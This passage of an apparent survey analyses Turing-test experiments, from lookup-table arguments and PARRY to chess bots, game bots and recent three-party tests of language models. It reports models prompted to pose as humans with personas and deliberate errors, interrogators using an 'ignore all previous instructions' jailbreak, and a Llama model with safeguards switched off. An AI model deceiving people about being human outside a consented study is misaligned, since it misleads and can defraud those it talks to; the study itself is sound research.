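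| Five questions, each from the same list of 100 | 100 choices per turn | About 10 billion |
| One free question of ten words | About 10¹⁵ likely questions | About 10¹⁵ |
| Five-minute typed chat | 100 words of his own choice | About 10¹⁵⁰ |

If a reply takes 100 bytes, 10 billion of them fit on a one-terabyte disk. A table for the single free question needs 100 petabytes, which a large data centre could store. Shieber's argument therefore rules out using a table of replies to pass a five-minute conversation with a curious judge, but not to pass a test that allows one question.

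In the one-word test, a machine that stored only one word would always give the same answer, and judges who compared notes would notice. McDermott makes it a condition of Block's argument that judges cannot compare notes. A machine that stored a table of answers from a few thousand people and picked one at random would avoid this problem, because it would send each word about as often as people do. That is close to a pure encoding failure, and the machine would not need to understand any word in the table.

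Chess endings show that a long test may also fail to rule out a lookup table. A table for conversation has to store whole histories, because a good reply may depend on anything said earlier, but a good chess move depends almost entirely on the current position. Two kings and a rook can be placed on the board in at most 64 × 63 × 62 ways, and either side may be to move, which gives just under 500,000 positions. A table containing all of them covers the ending however long the judge plays.

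Programmers have built such tables for every position with seven or fewer pieces, counting kings and leaving castling aside, and chess programs look up the result instead of calculating it. An ordinary endgame table would be a poor imitation of a human player, because it plays perfectly where people make mistakes. But the same half-million entries could hold the moves of a mediocre club player, including the mistakes. The judge would then see humanlike play from a machine that only looks up positions.

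### Ratings of invented names

French (1990), by contrast, argues in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* that even very short replies can expose a machine. His test asks witnesses to rate, from 0 to 10, how plausible "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. The first sounds awful and the second rather sweet. French attributes such reactions to associations that people acquire through experience and cannot list. "Flugly" reminds people of "snugly" and "cuddly", while "Flugblogs" reminds them of "blob" and "bog".

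The interrogator polls a group of people on 50 to 100 such questions, then puts the same questions to both witnesses and identifies as human the one whose ratings are closer to the group's average. French reasons that a machine which has never fallen off a bicycle or tasted a strawberry will lack many of these associations. Programmers can't supply them one by one, because the number of possible invented names is practically unlimited. The machine's ratings will therefore differ from the average more than a person's do. French concludes that the test detects specifically human intelligence and is a bad test of intelligence in general, just as a test that only a seagull could pass would be a bad test of flight.

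A rating on this scale carries at most 3.5 bits, much less than a word. The test's power comes from the judge's free choice of questions and from repetition. Suppose the human's rating is closer to the average than the machine's on only 60 per cent of questions. If the questions are independent, the human will still be closer on most questions in about 97 out of 100 tests with 100 questions each. Replies are narrow in both the toe-stepping test and French's rating test. A stored table can pass the first, but it has no entry for a name that the judge has just made up for the second.

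Turney (2001) disputed the claim that a machine can get these associations only by living as people do. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, he tried to get them from text. He used a search engine that covered about 350 million web pages to count how often words beginning with "Flu" appeared near "actress", "accountant" and "bear", and converted the frequencies into ratings from 1 to 10. As a name, "Flugly" scored 1 for a glamorous actress, 2 for an accountant in a comedy and 10 for a teddy bear, the same order as French's intuitions.

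This match is weaker evidence than it looks. Turney's method always gives the lowest frequency a 1 and the highest a 10, so only the accountant's score could vary. A random order would have matched French's one time in six. The actress result rests on a single web page and the accountant's on four. Worse, the search used only the first three letters of the name, so "Flugblogs" would also have scored 10 as a name for a teddy bear. French and Christophe Labiouse replied in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* that the method fails even on simple questions of this kind, because it ignores context and the relations between words.

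Modern language models make the step much more doubtful. They learn from far more text than Turney could search, and they take account of context. Gonçalves takes their success to show that a machine can master language from patterns of use. Their success doesn't settle whether they rate new names as people do. An interrogator could find out by following French's procedure with names that have never appeared in print.

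The interrogator would need a better decision rule than French's, however, because his favours whoever is closest to the average, and individual people are often far from it. If people's ratings of a name are spread around the average with a standard deviation of 2 points, a typical person is about 1.6 points away. A machine that was always 1 point away would then beat the human at French's test. An interrogator who also considered how far each witness departs from the average could recognise the machine because its ratings were too typical, so mistaking it for the human under French's rule would be a readout failure.

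### PARRY and the silent patient

In 1972 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford published a trial of PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid man who believed gangsters were after him. PARRY searched the interviewer's remarks for key phrases and kept running scores for fear, anger and mistrust. As the scores rose, its answers became more hostile or evasive. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real patient by teletype and rated how paranoid the replies were. Colby hadn't told them that one of the patients was a program, so this part of the trial compared symptoms and didn't test whether they could tell the program from a person.

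Colby's group mailed pairs of transcripts, one from a patient and one from PARRY, to 100 psychiatrists and asked which was which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. The group then asked 100 computer scientists, and 32 of the 67 who replied were right. Both results are about what guessing would produce, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first runs from about 36 to 67 per cent, so psychiatrists in general might be right as often as two times out of three.

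The setting also removed nearly everything that makes a conversation hard to fake. The interviewers had no reason to suspect a machine, so they asked what doctors ask patients, and none of them tried to trip it up with arithmetic or an invented name. The people who knew about the machine could only read the transcripts. PARRY's role as a paranoid patient hid its remaining weaknesses. When it misunderstood a question and changed the subject, a reader who expected paranoia would take the evasion for a symptom, though the same reply from a program posing as a healthy person would have looked like a fault.

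Colby offered PARRY as a model of how paranoia works and used its resemblance to patients in the trial as evidence for the model. Weizenbaum answered in 1974 with a mock report in the *Communications of the ACM*, announcing a program that simulated an autistic patient who does not speak. The program responded to every remark exactly as the patient would, by not answering, and it could run on an electric typewriter with no computer attached. If matching a patient's replies were enough to validate a model of his illness, the typewriter would be a valid model of autism.

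The retort refutes the general principle but is less damaging to PARRY. PARRY had to produce different replies to different remarks and become more suspicious when an interviewer threatened it, so its model could have failed in ways that a silent typewriter could not. Colby's evidence was weak because many other sets of rules could have produced similar interviews, as we would expect from Harnad's argument. Weizenbaum's typewriter is the limiting case, in which both witnesses always send the same message. The total variation distance between them is zero, so even with a longer interview or a more expert psychiatrist, the judge could tell the patient from the typewriter only by going into the room.

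## Experiments in which people judge moves and gestures

Since Turing's chess game, experimenters have run similar tests using chess, video games or just button presses. Most also asked the judges how they recognized the machine.

### Mistakes at the chessboard

*Turing Tests in Chess* (Eisma, Koerts and de Winter, 2024) came closest to repeating Turing's experiment. Twenty-four chess players each played eight five-minute games, two against each of four opponents. One opponent was a man with a modest rating. The others were Maia, which learned from human games to predict people's moves, and the engine Stockfish at level 4 of 20 and at full strength. The players had planned to spot engines by how quickly they answered difficult positions, but an experimenter entered every reply after about ten seconds, which removed that cue. The games began from balanced positions at move ten, so memorised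 openings were no help. After each game, the player said whether the opponent was a human or an engine.

| Opponent | Games judged "human", of 48 | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 34 | – |
| Maia | 33 | 0.51 |
| Weakened Stockfish | 18 | 0.67 |
| Full Stockfish | 12 | 0.73 |

The detectability figures combine the verdicts on each program with those on the human. Maia's figure of 0.51 is at chance level, though with so few games the margin of error is about 0.09 either way.

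Players who thought they faced a person mostly cited blunders and missed tactics as evidence. But weakened Stockfish also blunders, because it plays like a strong engine that occasionally picks an inferior move. Players thinking aloud used words such as "strange" and "weird" more often against it than against any other opponent. To pass as human, a program therefore has to make the kinds of mistakes that people make, as Maia learned to do.

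In some of the 14 games where players mistook the man for an engine, they attributed his simple errors to a weak program. Eisma and colleagues compare this with a study of people watching a self-driving car pass. Some onlookers thought its hard braking must be human, because a computer would drive cautiously, while others thought a computer had noticed an obstacle too late.

The opponents' playing strength is a serious confounder. The players had an average rating of 1564, the man was rated 1136, and the version of Maia imitated players rated about 1100. Weakened Stockfish was slightly stronger than the average player, and nobody can beat Stockfish at full strength. The players mostly beat the man and Maia and mostly lost to Stockfish, so a player who guessed "engine" after every loss would have done quite well. Turing avoided this problem by pairing a poor player with a poor machine. The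 same man also played all 48 human games, so the experiment shows only that Maia was hard to tell from him, not from people in general.

Stronger players seemed more likely to take Maia for a human, although the correlation of 0.38 was just short of statistical significance. Eisma and colleagues suggest that these players were better at recognising humanlike moves but didn't realise that an engine could produce them. If so, knowing more about chess makes judges less accurate when their ideas about machines are outdated.

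In *Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) recruited 14 club chess players rated at least 1700 and kept as judges the 12 who answered correctly on at least 14 of 20 recorded excerpts in a trial. Each judge then watched ten replays, with five moves by each side and no clock, and said which player was the AI. The experiment compared two versions of a language model that consults a chess engine. One, called LLAMIA, receives the engine's internal signals as well as its written advice, while the other receives only the advice.

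The judges identified the twin in 72 per cent of trials and LLAMIA in 39 per cent. They said that the twin's moves felt "too consistent" and that it never played a dubious one. They could name no cue in 38 per cent of cases for LLAMIA, against 5 per cent for the twin. LLAMIA's training data included 500,000 positions paired with the moves that people had played in them, although Harini and colleagues say that it had no training on human moves. They credit the engine's internal signals, which may still explain the difference between the two, since the twin had the same training.

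The score of 39 per cent may be the result of guessing. The 12 judges watched ten replays each, which gives only 120 verdicts, and some of those concerned the twin or games between people. If a third of them were about LLAMIA, the margin of error is about 15 points, which is too wide to rule out guessing. Five moves are also very little evidence, since even an ideal judge can need dozens. If the score were reliable, it would mean that the judges had detected a real difference and misread it.

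### Thinking time and resignations

In ordinary online chess, players also see how long an opponent thinks and when the opponent resigns. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a program that imitates both. The researchers trained it on 91 million fast online games to predict a person's next move, how long the person would think about it and when the person would resign. On games it had not seen, its predicted thinking times correlated with the real ones at 0.70. It resigned in 86 per cent of the positions where the human player had resigned, and almost never in others.

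Several versions of Allie, and Maia, then played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on the chess site Lichess. The players all knew that their opponent was a program, so their comments are evidence of what people look for, but not of whether they would have noticed a machine. One player wrote that Allie "resigned at the exact time a human would", while another had never got it to resign. One was impressed that it moved fast at the right times. Another found it odd that Allie took a few seconds to capture a rook, because a person who had planned the combination would have captured at once.

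In a survey after the games, 28.9 per cent of players strongly agreed that Allie was humanlike, compared with 24.8 per cent for Maia, which models neither thinking time nor resignation. The gain from modelling these two behaviours is small, but the players' knowledge that they were facing a bot may have limited it. One player said he wouldn't have suspected anything in a normal game. Players also complained that Allie blundered late in the game, although Zhang and colleagues found that its predictions of human moves became more accurate towards the end. Both can be true, since many late moves are easy to predict and opponents remember a single bad blunder.

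In *Can You Tell if You're Playing a Bot?*, an informal test on Chess.com, a blogger arranged games for five players, told them afterwards that one of their opponents had been a bot, and asked which. The bot was Maia, and 73 per cent of the guesses were right. One player identified it because it had lost on time instead of resigning. Another identified it because it didn't speed up when the clock was running down, but that delay came from the blogger, who was copying Maia's moves across by hand and couldn't keep up.

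In a 2022 study in *Science Robotics*, Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska gave participants little more than timing to judge by. Each participant sat beside the humanoid robot iCub, and both pressed buttons in response to coloured targets. Sometimes a person in another room controlled the robot's presses, and sometimes a program did. When the program varied its reaction times over a human range, participants could not tell which was in control. The programmed times were still distributed differently from human ones within that range. Someone who had recorded and plotted enough of them could have seen the difference, so this was a readout failure. People apparently notice when a partner's timing is too regular, but not how its variation is distributed.

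### Reacting to the other player

A judge who takes part in a game can also see whether the other side responds to him. Hingston (2009), in *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots*, turned the shooting game *Unreal Tournament* into the BotPrize, a contest that ran every year from 2008 to 2012. According to a UT Austin press release, *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012), bots and a similar number of people try to eliminate one another, and every player carries an extra "judging gun" for tagging opponents as human or bot. In 2012 the human judges rated the two winning bots, MirrorBot and UT^2, as human 52 per cent of the time, while human players averaged 40 per cent.

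Gizmodo, a technology news site, objected that people should have scored 100 per cent, so the judges had failed to recognise human behaviour. The scores support this objection. If judges call 40 per cent of people human and 48 per cent of the winning bots machines, detectability is 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. The average person in the game would not have reached the score of more than 50 per cent required for the main prize. The bots' victory is therefore good evidence that the judges had a poor idea of how people play, but much weaker evidence that the bots played like people. The judges were also being shot at in the game and had little time to study anyone.

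MirrorBot's 52.2 per cent was the highest score in the contest's history. In *MirrorBot*, the bot's programmer, Mihai Polceanu, attributes much of this score to the way it copies other players' behaviour. Movements copied from a person are already human, so the bot can use them without a theory of how people move. Copying also makes the bot seem responsive. If a judge stops shooting and jumps up and down to see what happens, a bot that jumps too appears to have noticed and joined in, whereas an ordinary bot would carry on as before.

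A suspicious judge could expose the bot's copying by doing something pointless and checking whether the bot did the same. He would have to compare its movements with his own, because each movement looks human by itself. We can't tell from the contest how much the copying helped, because UT^2 did about equally well with a different method, which included replaying recorded human movements when it got stuck.

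An experiment with a much narrower channel separates humanlike movement from responsiveness. In *Perceptual Interactions in a Minimalist Virtual Environment* (2009), Auvray, Lenay and Stewart put pairs of blindfolded people in different rooms, where each moved a cursor along the same invisible line. A device gave a person's finger the same tap whenever their cursor met the partner's cursor, a stationary object, or a lure that moved exactly as the partner did but a fixed distance away. Participants had to click when they believed they were touching the other person.

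Most of the clicks were right, even though the lure's movements were human. But a touch from the partner was no more likely to produce a click than a touch from the lure. The participants succeeded because they met each other more often than they met the lure. Someone who feels a tap tends to turn back to find what caused it. When two people touch, both feel it and turn back, so they keep meeting. When someone touches the lure, the partner feels nothing and keeps moving, and the lure moves too.

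A single tap gave no information about its cause, because every tap was identical. The evidence came from the sequence of taps that two people produced by searching for each other, so participants had to move to get it. This makes the experiment a better case for live tests than a chess game, in which even a program that doesn't model its opponent has to answer the last move. The experiment also shows that responsiveness is weak evidence of a human, since a program that turned back after every tap would also have kept meeting the participant.

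### Walking across a game map

Judges who watch recordings cannot test responsiveness. The Mario AI Championship, a programming contest, included a Turing test track in 2012 for programs that played a clone of *Super Mario Bros.* in a humanlike way. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues, 2021) cites that contest and the BotPrize as precedents for its study of a simpler task, in which a game character runs across a map to a target.

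The researchers recruited 60 judges through their organisation's internal mailing lists and showed each judge ten pairs of videos. Six pairs showed a human player and a program, and the judge said which was more likely to be human. Half of the judges saw a "hybrid" program that received a coarse depth image of the scene, and they picked out the human 84 per cent of the time. The others saw a "symbolic" program that navigated using a few numbers, such as the distance and angle to the target, and they were right 77 per cent of the time. Two classifiers that received only map coordinates labelled 85 per cent of test recordings correctly, so the characters' routes alone contained plenty of evidence.

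In the remaining four pairs, judges compared the two programs with each other. Judges who had been comparing the hybrid program with people chose the hybrid as the more human 78 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for those who had been comparing the symbolic program with people. Devlin and colleagues suspect that the other videos influenced these choices. If so, a witness's score depends partly on which other witnesses are in the test.

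Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, then built a program designed to pass as human. They saw that the hybrid program swung the camera about, ran into walls and sometimes moved too slowly, so they retrained it with a penalty for each fault and let it turn by smaller angles. Online workers each judged six pairs of videos, with 50 workers for each older program and 92 for the new one. The median judge picked the human video in five of six pairs against either older program, but in only three of six against the new one.

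The judges mostly explained their answers by how smoothly a character moved, whether it seemed to have a purpose and whether it avoided obstacles. One judge preferred a character that ran straight to its destination over one that ran in circles and into objects. The penalties had addressed much of what judges complain about.

Milani and colleagues count a program as passing if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the median score includes one half. With six pairs per judge, this criterion can miss small differences. If every judge were right 55 per cent of the time, the median score would most likely still be three out of six. All 92 judges also saw the same six pairs, so the result is much more precise about those twelve videos than about the program's behaviour in general.

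The wording of the question matters even more. Devlin and colleagues asked which video was more likely to be human, whereas Milani and colleagues asked which one moved "more like a human would in the real world". They chose this wording because they wanted convincing game characters and weren't trying to deceive players about who was in control. But a person steering with a keyboard and mouse may move the character in ways nobody walks. A judge could recognise the person's video by its clumsy steering and still correctly choose the program's as more natural. Scores near one half on this question therefore don't show that the judges couldn't tell the two apart.

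The retraining changed only the program's style of movement. All three programs learned to reach the target reliably, in about 12 seconds, and the new one received the same reward for getting there as the old ones. A designer can evidently make a program look human without changing its goal. Smooth running in such a video would not reveal a hidden goal. To notice one, a judge would have to know where the character was supposed to go and see it head somewhere else.

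## Experiments in which people judge single words and short chats

A word can carry more information than a chess move, but judges can use it only if they know how people and machines choose their words. *A Minimal Turing Test* (McCoy and Ullman, 2018) measured people's beliefs about this by limiting communication to a single word.

### One word

McCoy and Ullman asked people to imagine standing with a smart robot before a judge who cannot see either of them. Each gives the judge one word from an English dictionary. Whichever the judge takes for the human will live, and the other will die. The 936 participants in the analysis gave 428 different words. The most common was "love", which 134 people chose, followed by "compassion", "human" and "please".

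The researchers then grouped the words by meaning, took the most common word from each of ten groups and paired each word with every other, making 45 pairs. Each of 2,084 new participants saw one pair and said which word came from a human. "Poop" did best overall, ahead of "love", "mercy" and "compassion", and "robot" did worst. "Human" also did badly, perhaps because judges thought it too obvious a choice for a real person.

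On average, 70 per cent of the people who judged a pair agreed on the answer. This figure measures agreement rather than accuracy, because people had supplied every word. Random guessing would have produced average agreement of about 56 per cent, because with about 46 judges per pair, one word usually comes out ahead by luck. Still, the majority was statistically significant in 29 of the 45 pairs, so the judges shared some ideas about what a robot would say.

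McCoy and Ullman also worked out what an ideal judge would do. Suppose one witness says *u* and the other says *v*. The judge compares the probability that a human says *u* and a robot says *v* with the probability of the reverse. This amounts to giving each word a strength,

F(u) = P(u | human) / P(u | robot),

and choosing the stronger word. The judges here had no robot to observe, so they had to imagine how often one would say each word, and the experiment measured their beliefs about machines. They seem to have pictured a robot without feelings or bodily functions. A language model trained on human writing can easily produce words about either.

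The participants who chose the words weren't very good at predicting these beliefs. Across the ten words, the correlation between how many people chose a word and how well it did with judges was only 0.18, although ten words are too few to measure the correlation precisely.

### One answer at a time

For *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2025), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI models on six tasks. They showed the answers one at a time to 1,916 judges, who said whether each came from a human or a machine. The study covers 72,191 trials. (This is a different team from the one behind the chess program Allie.)

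| What the judge saw | Human answers called human | Machine answers called machine | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word associated with a cue word | 58% | 47% | 0.53 |
| A caption for a picture | 67% | 46% | 0.57 |
| A recorded chat | 66% | 47% | 0.57 |
| Three words for things in a picture | 53% | 63% | 0.58 |
| The main colour of a picture | 55% | 61% | 0.58 |
| Eye movements across a picture | 63% | 50% | 0.57 |

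The judges did no better with recorded chats of up to 24 messages than with captions, although the chats contained far more text. The speakers were discussing set topics such as films and sport and had not been asked to prove anything about themselves, and the judges could only read the transcripts. They judged Blenderbot, an older chatbot, to be human in 67 per cent of its chats with other machines, and judged people to be human in only 64 per cent of chats between people.

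The human judges scored low largely because they missed evidence that was in the text. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a word or sentence. Given a single sentence from a chat, it recognised 65 per cent of the human sentences and 67 per cent of the machine ones, a detectability of 0.66. The human judges had scored 0.57 with the whole chat. The classifier reached about 0.78 on captions without seeing the pictures, and it also did far better than people on single words. Blenderbot was the easiest chatbot for the classifier to detect, although human judges found it the hardest.

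Part of the classifier's advantage came from training on thousands of labelled answers, while most human judges saw none. When the researchers cut its training to the small number of examples that some judges had received with feedback, people did better than the classifier on captions, the classifier kept its lead on single words, and the two were about equal on chats. The single-word result is also biased, because the embeddings came from some of the same models whose answers the classifier had to detect. Detection was almost perfect when the embedding model had also written the answers. The researchers pooled results from three classifiers to reduce this bias, but pooling can't remove it completely. In a fairer test, where the classifier had to detect a model absent from its training data, it still beat people on captions and single words, but not on chats.

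The team then ran a live test in which a judge used a phone app to question a person and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The app limited each conversation to 1, 5, 10 or 20 exchanges. The judges were right every time, even when the human witnesses tried to pass as machines.

Judges could recognise the model partly by its refusals. Asked about politics or killing, it might apologise and say it was an AI program. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a version of Meta's Llama 3 whose safeguards they had switched off. In 188 trials with up to eight exchanges, the judges no longer got every answer right, though they did better as the conversations grew longer.

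Live questioning may not be the only reason judges went from near-guesswork to certainty, because several other things changed at the same time. Live judges compared two witnesses side by side, chose their own topics and faced a different mix of models. They could also notice how long a reply took and how much the witness wrote, because the researchers' attempts to disguise this didn't fully succeed. The follow-up changed the model as well as its safeguards, so it doesn't show how much the refusals mattered. All of these models are also old. When the same team tested the newer GPT-4o on the six one-answer tasks, detectability was between 0.44 and 0.56.

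### Two minutes

*Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes the first month of the largest live test, an online game. Each player chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot, in messages of at most 100 characters, and then guessed which it was. Each side usually sent four or five messages. More than 1.5 million people played that month and made over 10 million guesses.

The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4. AI21 Labs, which made the game, instructed each bot to act as a particular kind of person. One persona was Maria, a witty production worker from Rio de Janeiro who made spelling mistakes, ignored capital letters and was bad at maths. The bots also received local news and weather, paused as if typing, and sometimes left the chat after offensive messages from a player.

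Players guessed correctly in 68 per cent of games. They recognised 73 per cent of people and 60 per cent of bots. Since they called only 27 per cent of people bots, they were more than twice as likely to suspect a bot as a person. Jannai and colleagues describe the 60 per cent figure as not much higher than chance, but that is true only for a player who calls half of all partners bots. Detectability was about 0.67, and the total variation distance between the two kinds of chat must have been at least 0.33.

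The overall accuracy of 68 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because players met humans more often than machines. For 73 per cent accuracy with humans and 60 per cent with machines to average out at 68, about three partners in five must have been human. A player who said "human" every time would therefore have been right in about 60 per cent of games. Jannai and colleagues compare the result with Turing's forecast of 70 per cent, but the uneven mix makes the two hard to compare, since Turing's interrogator questions one person and one machine together for five minutes.

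Some popular strategies failed because the designers had expected them. In about 26,000 chats with comments about spelling, players identified only 54.7 per cent of bots, presumably because they took the bots' deliberate errors as proof of a person. Questions about religion, relationships or personal opinions made almost no difference. Players did better in chats about geopolitical conflicts, identifying 68 per cent of bots. Some players also imitated bots for fun, which caused part of the error in recognising people.

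### Five and fifteen minutes

The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen ran tests closer to Turing's 1950 design, described in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, then judged which one was human. The first study used 126 students at the University of California San Diego, and the second used 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The two studies produced 1,023 games of up to five minutes, with a median of eight messages per game. In a third study, also on Prolific, every game lasted 15 minutes.

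The machines were three language models from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and, in the longer games, GPT-5), Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s. Some models received a minimal prompt, which told them to convince the interrogator that they were human and gave them background such as recent news. Others also received a persona prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator chose it over the real person.

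| Machine | Prompt | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 | Persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Minimal | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 17% |

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36 to 73 per cent across the two five-minute studies. It didn't change the model itself, so the score reflects both the model and the prompt. Bergen makes a similar distinction in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego news release, where he suggests that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models", though the rules call for this lying, as they do for the wrong sum in Turing's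 paper.

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50 per cent. This rule is lenient in small studies. GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt met it on Prolific with 32 wins in 76 games, but the same prompt failed clearly among the students. The ELIZA games provide a check on the interrogators, who were paying enough attention to spot this weak program most of the time. Some who judged ELIZA to be human thought it was too rude or sarcastic for an AI, so even these mistakes reflected their ideas about machines.

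Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind that Turing had imagined. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few tried either, though, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Interrogators were least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences, perhaps because models learn from a great deal of writing about both.

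Interrogators most often explained their choices by citing the style of the writing or the flow of the conversation. Their verdicts were more reliable when they noticed how directly a witness handled questions, or that a witness didn't know something an AI should know. Their accuracy did not consistently depend on how much they knew about language models or how often they used chatbots. The students were more accurate than the Prolific workers, possibly because they could ask each other about campus slang and places to eat.

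Jones and Bergen ran the 15-minute study to check whether interrogators had needed more time. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they tested GPT-5. Its win rate on Prolific was 59 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for GPT-4.5 in the earlier study, but the drop could come from the change of model or the extra time. LLaMa and ELIZA appeared in both Prolific studies, and their win rates were each about ten percentage points lower in the longer games. Each of these two drops could be chance on its own, but together they suggest that the longer conversations, or some other difference between the studies, helped the interrogators.

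LLaMa's drop also shows that a score closer to 50 per cent can wrongly suggest a better imitation of people. Its win rate fell from 65 to 56 per cent in the longer games, probably because interrogators made fewer mistakes. A 15-minute conversation contains everything in its first five minutes, so by the data processing inequality it can't give an ideal judge less evidence than a five-minute one.

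### Tests with other results

Machines have done poorly in some three-party tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, an earlier version of their paper, Jones and Bergen (2025) cite two tests of older language models in which judges identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time. One was by Restrepo Echavarría, and the other was reported in *The Imitation Game According to Turing* (2025), by Temtsin and colleagues.

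These results can be reconciled with the 73 per cent because the same model can pass or fail depending on its instructions and the design of the test. In Jones and Bergen's own study, interrogators identified GPT-4o with the minimal prompt as the machine in 78 per cent of games. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* reports an earlier test, with one witness at a time, in which GPT-4o's prompt called for informal language and spelling mistakes. Interrogators judged it human 77 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for real people. None of these studies supports a general conclusion that language models pass or fail the Turing test.

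The test can also be varied by having someone other than the interrogator judge the conversation. In *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025), 50 new participants each read 50 transcripts of live one-witness tests. They were right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the original interrogators, a difference that was not statistically significant. An earlier study by largely the same group had found a gap of 16 points, but its readers and interrogators came from different populations. In *Judging the Judges*, both groups were students from the same pool.

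The transcript readers still benefited from live questioning, because every transcript contained questions that an interrogator had chosen and followed up. The result is therefore weaker evidence against Turing's emphasis on live questioning than it seems. The experiment shows that asking the questions gave people little advantage in judging the answers, but it doesn't show that a fixed list of questions would have worked as well. Neither group was very accurate, so the interrogators may not have made good use of their freedom to choose questions. Rathi and colleagues point out that transcript readers matter in their own right, because on social media far more people read an exchange than take part in it.

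### When a machine wins more than half the time

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt as the human in 185 of its 254 games, or 73 per cent. If they had been unable to tell it from a person, they would have chosen it about half the time. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 67 to 78 per cent. Something in the conversations must have differed between GPT-4.5 and the people, and interrogators consistently mistook it for a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human.

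An interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right 73 per cent of the time. The student study came first, so someone who learned from it that people judge GPT-4.5 to be the human more often than the real person could have reversed the verdicts in the Prolific study and been right in 111 of 147 games. The two sources were therefore distinguishable, and the interrogators scored low because they misinterpreted the difference.

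The score also sets a minimum size for the difference. Choosing the human from a pair is the task AUROC measures, so the score can be at most ½ + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the total variation distance for a single conversation. If the two conversations in a game are treated as independent, a score of 73 per cent requires a TV of at least about a quarter.

Reversing the interrogators' verdicts works only against GPT-4.5 playing one character. Across all the machines tested, interrogators judged the machine to be the human in 479 of 1,023 five-minute games, so the reversed verdicts would have been right 47 per cent of the time. Against ELIZA, they would have been right in fewer than one game in four.

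In McCoy and Ullman's experiment, a program that always sent the word "poop" would probably beat most people, because the word matched the judges' idea of a person. Yet at most 25 of the 936 participants chose it, since the fourth most common word had only 25 votes. A judge who knew that the program always sent this word could therefore identify it in at least 97 per cent of games.

Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, argues that a machine with a win rate well above 50 per cent fails. He reads Turing's test as one of indistinguishability, not misidentification, so the machine has to seem exactly as normal as the average human witness. Judges bring their own ideal of normal behaviour, which human witnesses may not match. A machine that aims at this ideal will win too often, while one that aims at the actual witnesses will win half the time. Kabbach adds that the human witnesses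 are also acting, because they try to behave as they think the judges expect, so the test compares two performances.

He also warns that a score of exactly 50 per cent can be meaningless. If all the witnesses wrote in English and the judges knew no English, the judges would have to guess, and any machine would pass regardless of what it wrote.

Jones and Bergen anticipate the objection about high win rates and reply that people differ too. If two people competed as witnesses, one might win more often because of her personality or writing style, and nobody would conclude that she wasn't human. On this view, a machine needs only to seem more humanlike than most people, just as it might write better poems than most. They also wonder whether the human witnesses would have done as well if told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

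The reply is right about individuals, but the sources are still distinguishable. A person who won 73 per cent of her games would also be distinguishable from the other witnesses, and a judge who knew her style could pick her out. The reply does show that GPT-4.5 might still fall within the range of human behaviour. Researchers could test this by having pairs of people compete while the interrogator believes that one is a machine. If some people regularly won three games in four, GPT-4.5's score would be unusual but not outside the human range.

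Whether GPT-4.5's 73 per cent counts as a pass depends on the rule. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) sets the target for a three-party test at 50 per cent, which GPT-4.5 overshot. Turing compared the machine with a man imitating a woman, and *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) uses that game as the baseline for scoring the machine. Jones and Bergen had no such baseline, because their human witnesses were only being themselves. The difference between matching 50 per cent and exceeding it matters a great deal to researchers who want the model to stand in for people, because a higher score means the model differs from people in a way that even untrained judges react to. It hardly matters to someone worried about fraud, since a victim who finds a bot more convincing than a person doesn't know to reverse his verdict.

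### Adding the voice

Machines that do well in text can do badly when people hear them. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems that listen and reply in speech, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude. They recorded 28 people talking with the systems, mostly for 20 to 60 seconds, and put the recordings into an online game alongside conversations between people. The 397 players made 2,968 judgements about whether the second speaker was human.

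Players took the systems for human 7 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on the system. They recognised human speakers 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese. Comparing the best system with the lower human figure still gives a detectability of about 0.7.

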